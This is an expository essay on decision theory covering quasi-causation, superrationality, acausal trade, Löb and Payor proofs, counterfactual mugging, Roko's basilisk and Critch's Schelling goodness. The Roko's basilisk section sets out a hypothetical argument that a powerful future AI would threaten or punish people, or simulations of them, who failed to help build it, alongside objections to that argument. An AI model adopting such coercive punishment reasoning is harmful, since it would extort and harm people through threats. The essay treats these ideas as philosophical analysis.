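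Leslie causes only one of the deaths, because his double's arm throws the second stone. But by deciding to throw, he can ensure both. He calls this relation "quasi-causation" and thinks it is as good as causation for getting things done. The double equally ensures that Leslie throws. The two can see each other and even collide, but the argument would be the same if they were in separate galaxies.

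Leslie then plays a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica of himself. The payoffs are the same as before, but in minutes of freedom instead of dollars. Staying silent counts as cooperation and confessing as defection. Confessing gains him 1,000 extra minutes whatever the replica does, so a CDT solver confesses.

To show what is wrong with this argument, Leslie replaces the replica with an actor who watches him and copies what he does, with a tiny chance of error. The four outcomes are the same, and confessing still looks better whatever the actor does. Yet nobody should confess, because the actor would almost certainly confess too. Defenders of CDT can agree, since they apply the dominance argument only when the other party's act doesn't causally depend on the solver's. Leslie's example shows that the argument needs some such condition. He thinks the condition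 should also exclude the replica, because the replica is as certain to match him as the actor is.

Even if the replica matches Leslie's choice only 51% of the time, silence yields more minutes on average (510,000) than confession (491,000). If confessing alone added only one minute to the million, silence would have the higher average at any match rate above 50.00005%.

Leslie limits quasi-causation to connections between similar acts, so an act does not quasi-cause the conditions that led to it. If a gene causes both smoking and a disease, a smoker may help to ensure that an identical twin smokes too, but not that either of them has the gene. Leslie's view therefore agrees with FDT, not EDT, about the smoking lesion.

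He also applies the idea to elections. A voter who resembles millions of others may, by voting, ensure hundreds of other votes. Some of these will be for the opposing party, because its supporters also resemble the voter in how readily they turn out. The voter's side gains only the difference between the extra votes for each party.

### Superrationality

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a similar idea in *Scientific American*. Two good mathematicians who work on the same problem will reach the same answer without talking to each other. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they expect this of one another in games. In a game that looks the same to every player, they consider only the outcomes in which all of them follow the same strategy and choose the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate with each other but defect against a player who isn't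 superrational.

People who follow the same strategy can still act differently. In Hofstadter's platonia dilemma, a trillionaire writes to 20 people and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends a telegram by noon the next day, provided that exactly one of them does. Sending a telegram costs nothing and is the only way to win, so 20 ordinary game theorists all send one and get nothing. Superrational players each roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on 1. This gives them about a 38% chance that exactly one telegram arrives, which is the best they can do without communicating.

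This method requires superrational players to reason alike but roll their dice independently. Leslie and his double couldn't use it, because in a perfectly symmetrical universe their dice would always land on the same number.

### Is the reasoning circular?

Gaifman thinks Hofstadter's argument breaks the acyclicity principle, which bars solvers from using their own choice as a reason for that choice. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 11 and the other gets nothing. The superrational player reasons that both players are rational, so they will choose alike, and that cooperating together is better than defecting together. The claim that they will choose alike depends on how the player will choose, and Gaifman sees no way to restate it without that dependence.

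Gaifman adds that the player can repeat the reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion. If the argument is good, the other player will accept it and cooperate. But defecting against a cooperator pays 11 instead of 10, so the player should defect. He finds the same fault in the argument that twins should cooperate because they reason alike.

An EDT solver can reply without appealing to reasons, using only a correlation between the two players' acts. Gaifman accepts arguments of this form if there is independent evidence for the correlation, but he denies that resemblance is enough. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms will land heads about equally often, yet the result of one toss is no evidence about the other. If r is the average probability that one player's act matches the other's, the correlation is 2r − 1. Leslie's dilemma requires r to be above 0.5005, so the correlation must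 be above 0.001. Gaifman thinks it would take very strong evidence to establish even a correlation that small.

His comparison assumes that everyone knows the coins are fair. If the coins might share an unknown bias, heads on one is evidence that the other will land heads too. Similarly, when solvers don't yet know how they will choose, their own choice is evidence of what a twin will choose. If they consider every rate of cooperation equally likely, the match rate is two-thirds, as it was for the EDT agent facing its copy. In Leslie's dilemma, silence is then worth about 667,000 minutes and confession about 334,000.

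FDT avoids the second turn of Gaifman's circle in another way. It compares the result if the shared procedure returns "cooperate" with the result if it returns "defect", without having to predict which it will return. A player who decides to defect because the twin will cooperate is assuming that the twin's choice would stay the same when their own changes, which is like expecting two identical calculators to give different answers to the same problem. FDT's method works for an exact copy, but applying it to two people who are merely alike requires specifying how much of their reasoning is shared.

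Gaifman's demand for evidence is much harder to meet when the parties can never make contact. He recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because the solver has seen the predictor succeed over many rounds. No one could record how an unreachable civilisation responded to our choices.

### Trading without contact

Twins face the same choice, but two civilisations may want quite different things. In acausal trade, each gives the other something it values because it expects the other to do likewise. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, uses the example of a civilisation A that cares about animal welfare and a civilisation B that cares about beautiful paperclips. Suppose either can give up 1 unit of what it wants in order to produce 5 units of what the other wants. The trade would then work like this:

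1. A works out that a civilisation like B probably exists and would value paperclips.
2. A also works out that B can reason in the same way about A.
3. A predicts B's policy, and finds that B will help animals only if B's model of A shows A making paperclips.
4. A adopts the matching policy, and will make paperclips only if its model of B shows B helping animals.
5. If both models are accurate and both civilisations expect the exchange, A makes the paperclips and B helps the animals. Each gives up 1 and gains 5, though neither ever sees what it has gained.

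Several conditions have to hold:

- **Mutual modelling.** Each side must be able to predict the other's policy. Let d be how much more likely B is to help if A helps than if A doesn't. Helping is worthwhile for A only if 5d is more than 1, so d must be above 0.2.
- **A shared idea of the bargain.** The two sides can't haggle, so each must independently arrive at the same rate of exchange between paperclips and happy animals.
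- **Conditional policies.** If B would help animals whatever A did, d would be zero, and A could keep its unit. The same is true if B would never help.
- **Concern for distant places.** A must care about animals that it will never observe. A civilisation that cares only about its own surroundings has nothing to gain.

A CDT solver takes part only if it thinks it may be the model of A that B is running. An EDT solver takes part only if its own choice is good evidence about B's, and an FDT solver only if B's choice depends on the same reasoning as its own. Correctly guessing what B wants is not enough for an EDT or FDT solver to take part.

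### How the regress can end

If A and B predict each other by simulation, A's simulation of B must include B's simulation of A, and so on without end. One solution is to let each level stop at random, as in recursive joint simulation. Critch prefers proofs, which take much less computation and don't have to contain one another.

Suppose each side runs a program that helps if it can prove that the other side will help. Let S be the statement that both help. If there were a proof of S, each program would find it and help, so S would be true. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof of S exists, so both sides help. The same theorem keeps the solver from crossing in Troll Bridge.

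Critch also recommends a simpler result, Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group helps, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Each member adopts the policy of helping if it is provable that a proof of x would make x true. The group's cooperation then follows in six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement remains true whatever else one assumes.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended, using line 1, into a proof of the weaker statement.
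3. □(□x → x) → x, because of the policy that everyone has adopted.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 has now been proved.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof doesn't involve reasoning about what A thinks B thinks A will do. But line 3 requires the members to know one another's policies exactly, as programs that can read each other's code might. Civilisations that only guess at each other's policies couldn't write that line. One reviewer of Critch's post is unconvinced that proofs are the right model of acausal trade, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the result far beyond simple programs in a prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer still expects mathematicians to find some other justification for superrationality.

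### Choosing a policy before seeing the facts

Some of these bargains are worth making only before the facts are known. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for $100 if a coin lands tails and, if it lands heads, rewards those who would have paid on tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $1,000,000 | −$100 | $499,950 |
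| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy, even with a fallible predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.005% of the time. After the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. A CDT solver who is certain of being real refuses, and so does an EDT solver, since paying can't be evidence that the coin landed heads. An FDT solver pays, because it chooses the policy that does best across both results.

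Traders can face the same problem. Suppose chance makes one of two distant civilisations rich and the other poor, and the rich one can give up 1 unit to provide 5 for the other. If both follow a policy of giving when rich, each gains an average of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1, or 2 units. But once a civilisation learns it is rich, it has nothing to gain from a poor partner. Only civilisations that stick to the policy they would have chosen before learning which was rich can insure each other.

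It is unclear how much of what they know a solver should ignore to choose like this. One version of the puzzle replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi that the predictor hadn't yet calculated. To justify paying, the solver has to treat the digit as if it could have been different, although mathematics fixes it. A solver could also ignore which predictor they have met, but they would then have to consider predictors who pay $1,000,000 to people who would refuse to pay. If the two kinds of predictor were equally likely, the rewards would cancel, and paying would only lose money.

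### Roko's basilisk

An agent that can offer a distant reward might also make a distant threat. In July 2010, a user called Roko described such a threat on the forum LessWrong. The argument, which became known as Roko's basilisk, has roughly these premises:

1. Someone will eventually build an extremely powerful AI with mostly good aims.
2. The AI will wish that it had existed sooner, because it could have done more good.
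3. It will be able to find out who knew that it might exist and didn't help to build it, and to punish them or simulations of them.
4. People who expect this punishment will work harder to build the AI.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes.
6. People alive now can work this out, so the threat reaches them before the AI exists.

On these premises, anyone who has read the argument must help to build the AI or face punishment. Roko reportedly meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the forum, rejected the argument but worried that a variant might work, and Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years, and the ban made the argument famous.

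The main objection is that threatening people who won't respond makes no sense. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a related point with a letter about termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor writes to a homeowner only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay $1,000 on reading the letter. An EDT owner pays, because paying is good evidence that the house is free of termites. But paying doesn't make termites rarer. If 1% of houses have them, owners who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and pay $990 on average. Owners who would refuse get it only when they have termites. FDT recommends refusing.

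Refusing doesn't protect people from an extortionist who punishes refusal even when the threat was unlikely to work. Suppose extortionists demand $1,000 and threaten damage worth $1,000,000. Most of them leave people alone if they expect a refusal, but a fraction k carry out the threat anyway. Someone who always pays loses $1,000, and someone who always refuses loses k × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better only if k is below one in 1,000. The objection to the basilisk therefore also needs a reason to think that the AI wouldn't punish people indiscriminately.

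One reason is that the AI could punish people only once it existed, and by then nothing it did would change when they had built it. A CDT agent would see no point in using resources on punishment, and neither would an EDT agent that already knew its own history. Yudkowsky argued that a friendly AI would have no incentive to carry out the punishment.

An FDT agent might still punish if people had helped only because they correctly predicted that it would. Yudkowsky's other objection is that people don't know nearly enough about a future AI to make this prediction. Someone frightened by Roko's post would have been frightened whether or not the eventual AI punished anyone. The AI would already have benefited from that fear, and punishing people would not increase the benefit.

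The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager also applies here. A different AI might punish those who helped build the basilisk, and nobody has good grounds for thinking one more likely than the other.

### Norms instead of bargains

Critch reports that thinking about acausal trade has harmed some people's mental health, and blames dwelling on the worst possible trades. Critch thinks that instead of looking for deals with particular partners, a civilisation should work out what many civilisations value and provide that, since many of them might then reward it at the same time. It could also influence which norms they all adopt, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch calls the result "acausal normalcy", because the norms would probably be much more familiar than a trade in paperclips.

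This would partly solve the problem of finding a shared bargain, since a simple norm is easier to guess than a rate of exchange. Critch thinks moral philosophers already do something similar when they ask which norms people would support after reflecting on whether to support them. Critch thinks the most likely shared norms concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Under this norm, aliens should get humanity's consent before they visit Earth.

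The reviewer who doubted the proofs agrees that it is useful to think about all the potential partners together, but has several objections to the rest:

- Human morality reflects human biology and life on Earth. Most civilisations might, for some reason unknown to us, hate logarithmic spirals, and humanity would be breaking that norm without realising it.
- Critch has produced little mathematics to show that boundaries would be central.
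- Powerful agents have less to fear from others, and so less reason to be nice to them.
- It is unclear whom the norms would protect. Humans may not be advanced enough to count, or their treatment of animals may already have marked them as defectors.

Critch doesn't claim that the norms enforce themselves. People often treat each other badly, and Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms either.

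### What most minds would say

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) suggests a way to identify these norms, building on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but haven't said where or when, and then every phone in the city stops working. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose the most obvious answer. Critch expects everyone to become more confident of that answer if ten strangers join the game.

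Critch applies this to moral questions. A population's Schelling answer to a question is the answer most of its members would give if they were all trying to give the most common answer and all knew this. An act is cosmically Schelling-good if "good" is the Schelling answer to whether the act is good or bad, for a population that includes every kind of civilisation. The verdict holds only when all else is equal, so lying can be Schelling-bad and still sometimes be justified.

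Stealing is Critch's main example:

1. It is easy to imagine a successful civilisation that condemns stealing, because plans depend on knowing who controls which resources.
2. It is hard to imagine one that praises stealing, because everyone would have to spend so much on guarding what they had.
3. Many different kinds of mind could notice this contrast.
4. Each would expect the others to notice it too, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer.

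Civilisations that steal could still recognise that this is the answer. Critch compares them to communities where nearly everyone knows they are expected to call premarital sex "bad", but most people have it anyway.

The argument depends heavily on how one words the question. Critch defines stealing as violating boundaries without permission in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Critch admits that this definition makes the first steps nearly automatic, and thinks the interesting part is how minds converge afterwards. One commenter would ask separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders, and expects many civilisations to approve of stealing from outsiders. Critch replies that groups belong to larger groups, which also do better without theft.

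Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that the question would occur to everyone. People who write software with AI agents routinely shut down an agent that has gone wrong and reuse its resources. A civilisation of agents that all served one central intelligence might do this constantly, and either approve of it or never think of it as a moral issue. Dai concludes that the norm against stealing depends on features of human life, such as having neighbours with different aims. Everyone in Critch's thought experiment answers the same question, so the Schelling answer could still be "bad", but that would reveal little about how such a civilisation behaves.

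Even in the Paris example, the answer depends on who is playing. A commenter who has lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Google's Gemini chose the Eiffel Tower when the commenter asked in English and the square when they asked in French.

Critch's case against stealing relies on the fact that civilisations with norms against it survive and grow, but nothing selects for good behaviour towards civilisations outside all causal contact. A commenter pointed out that Critch hadn't shown why stealing from them would be bad. Critch expects a broader notion of causation to eventually remove the distinction between causal and acausal cases, but hasn't yet shown how.

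Another commenter asked why anyone should act on a Schelling answer, and suggested that the Schelling answer to that question is to follow one's own moral sense. Critch replied that these norms should be one consideration among others, partly because humanity may one day meet other civilisations or because simulators may be observing it. Both reasons involve causal contact. A civilisation that will never have such contact has a self-interested reason to follow the norms only if others model it and treat what it cares about differently depending on whether it follows them.
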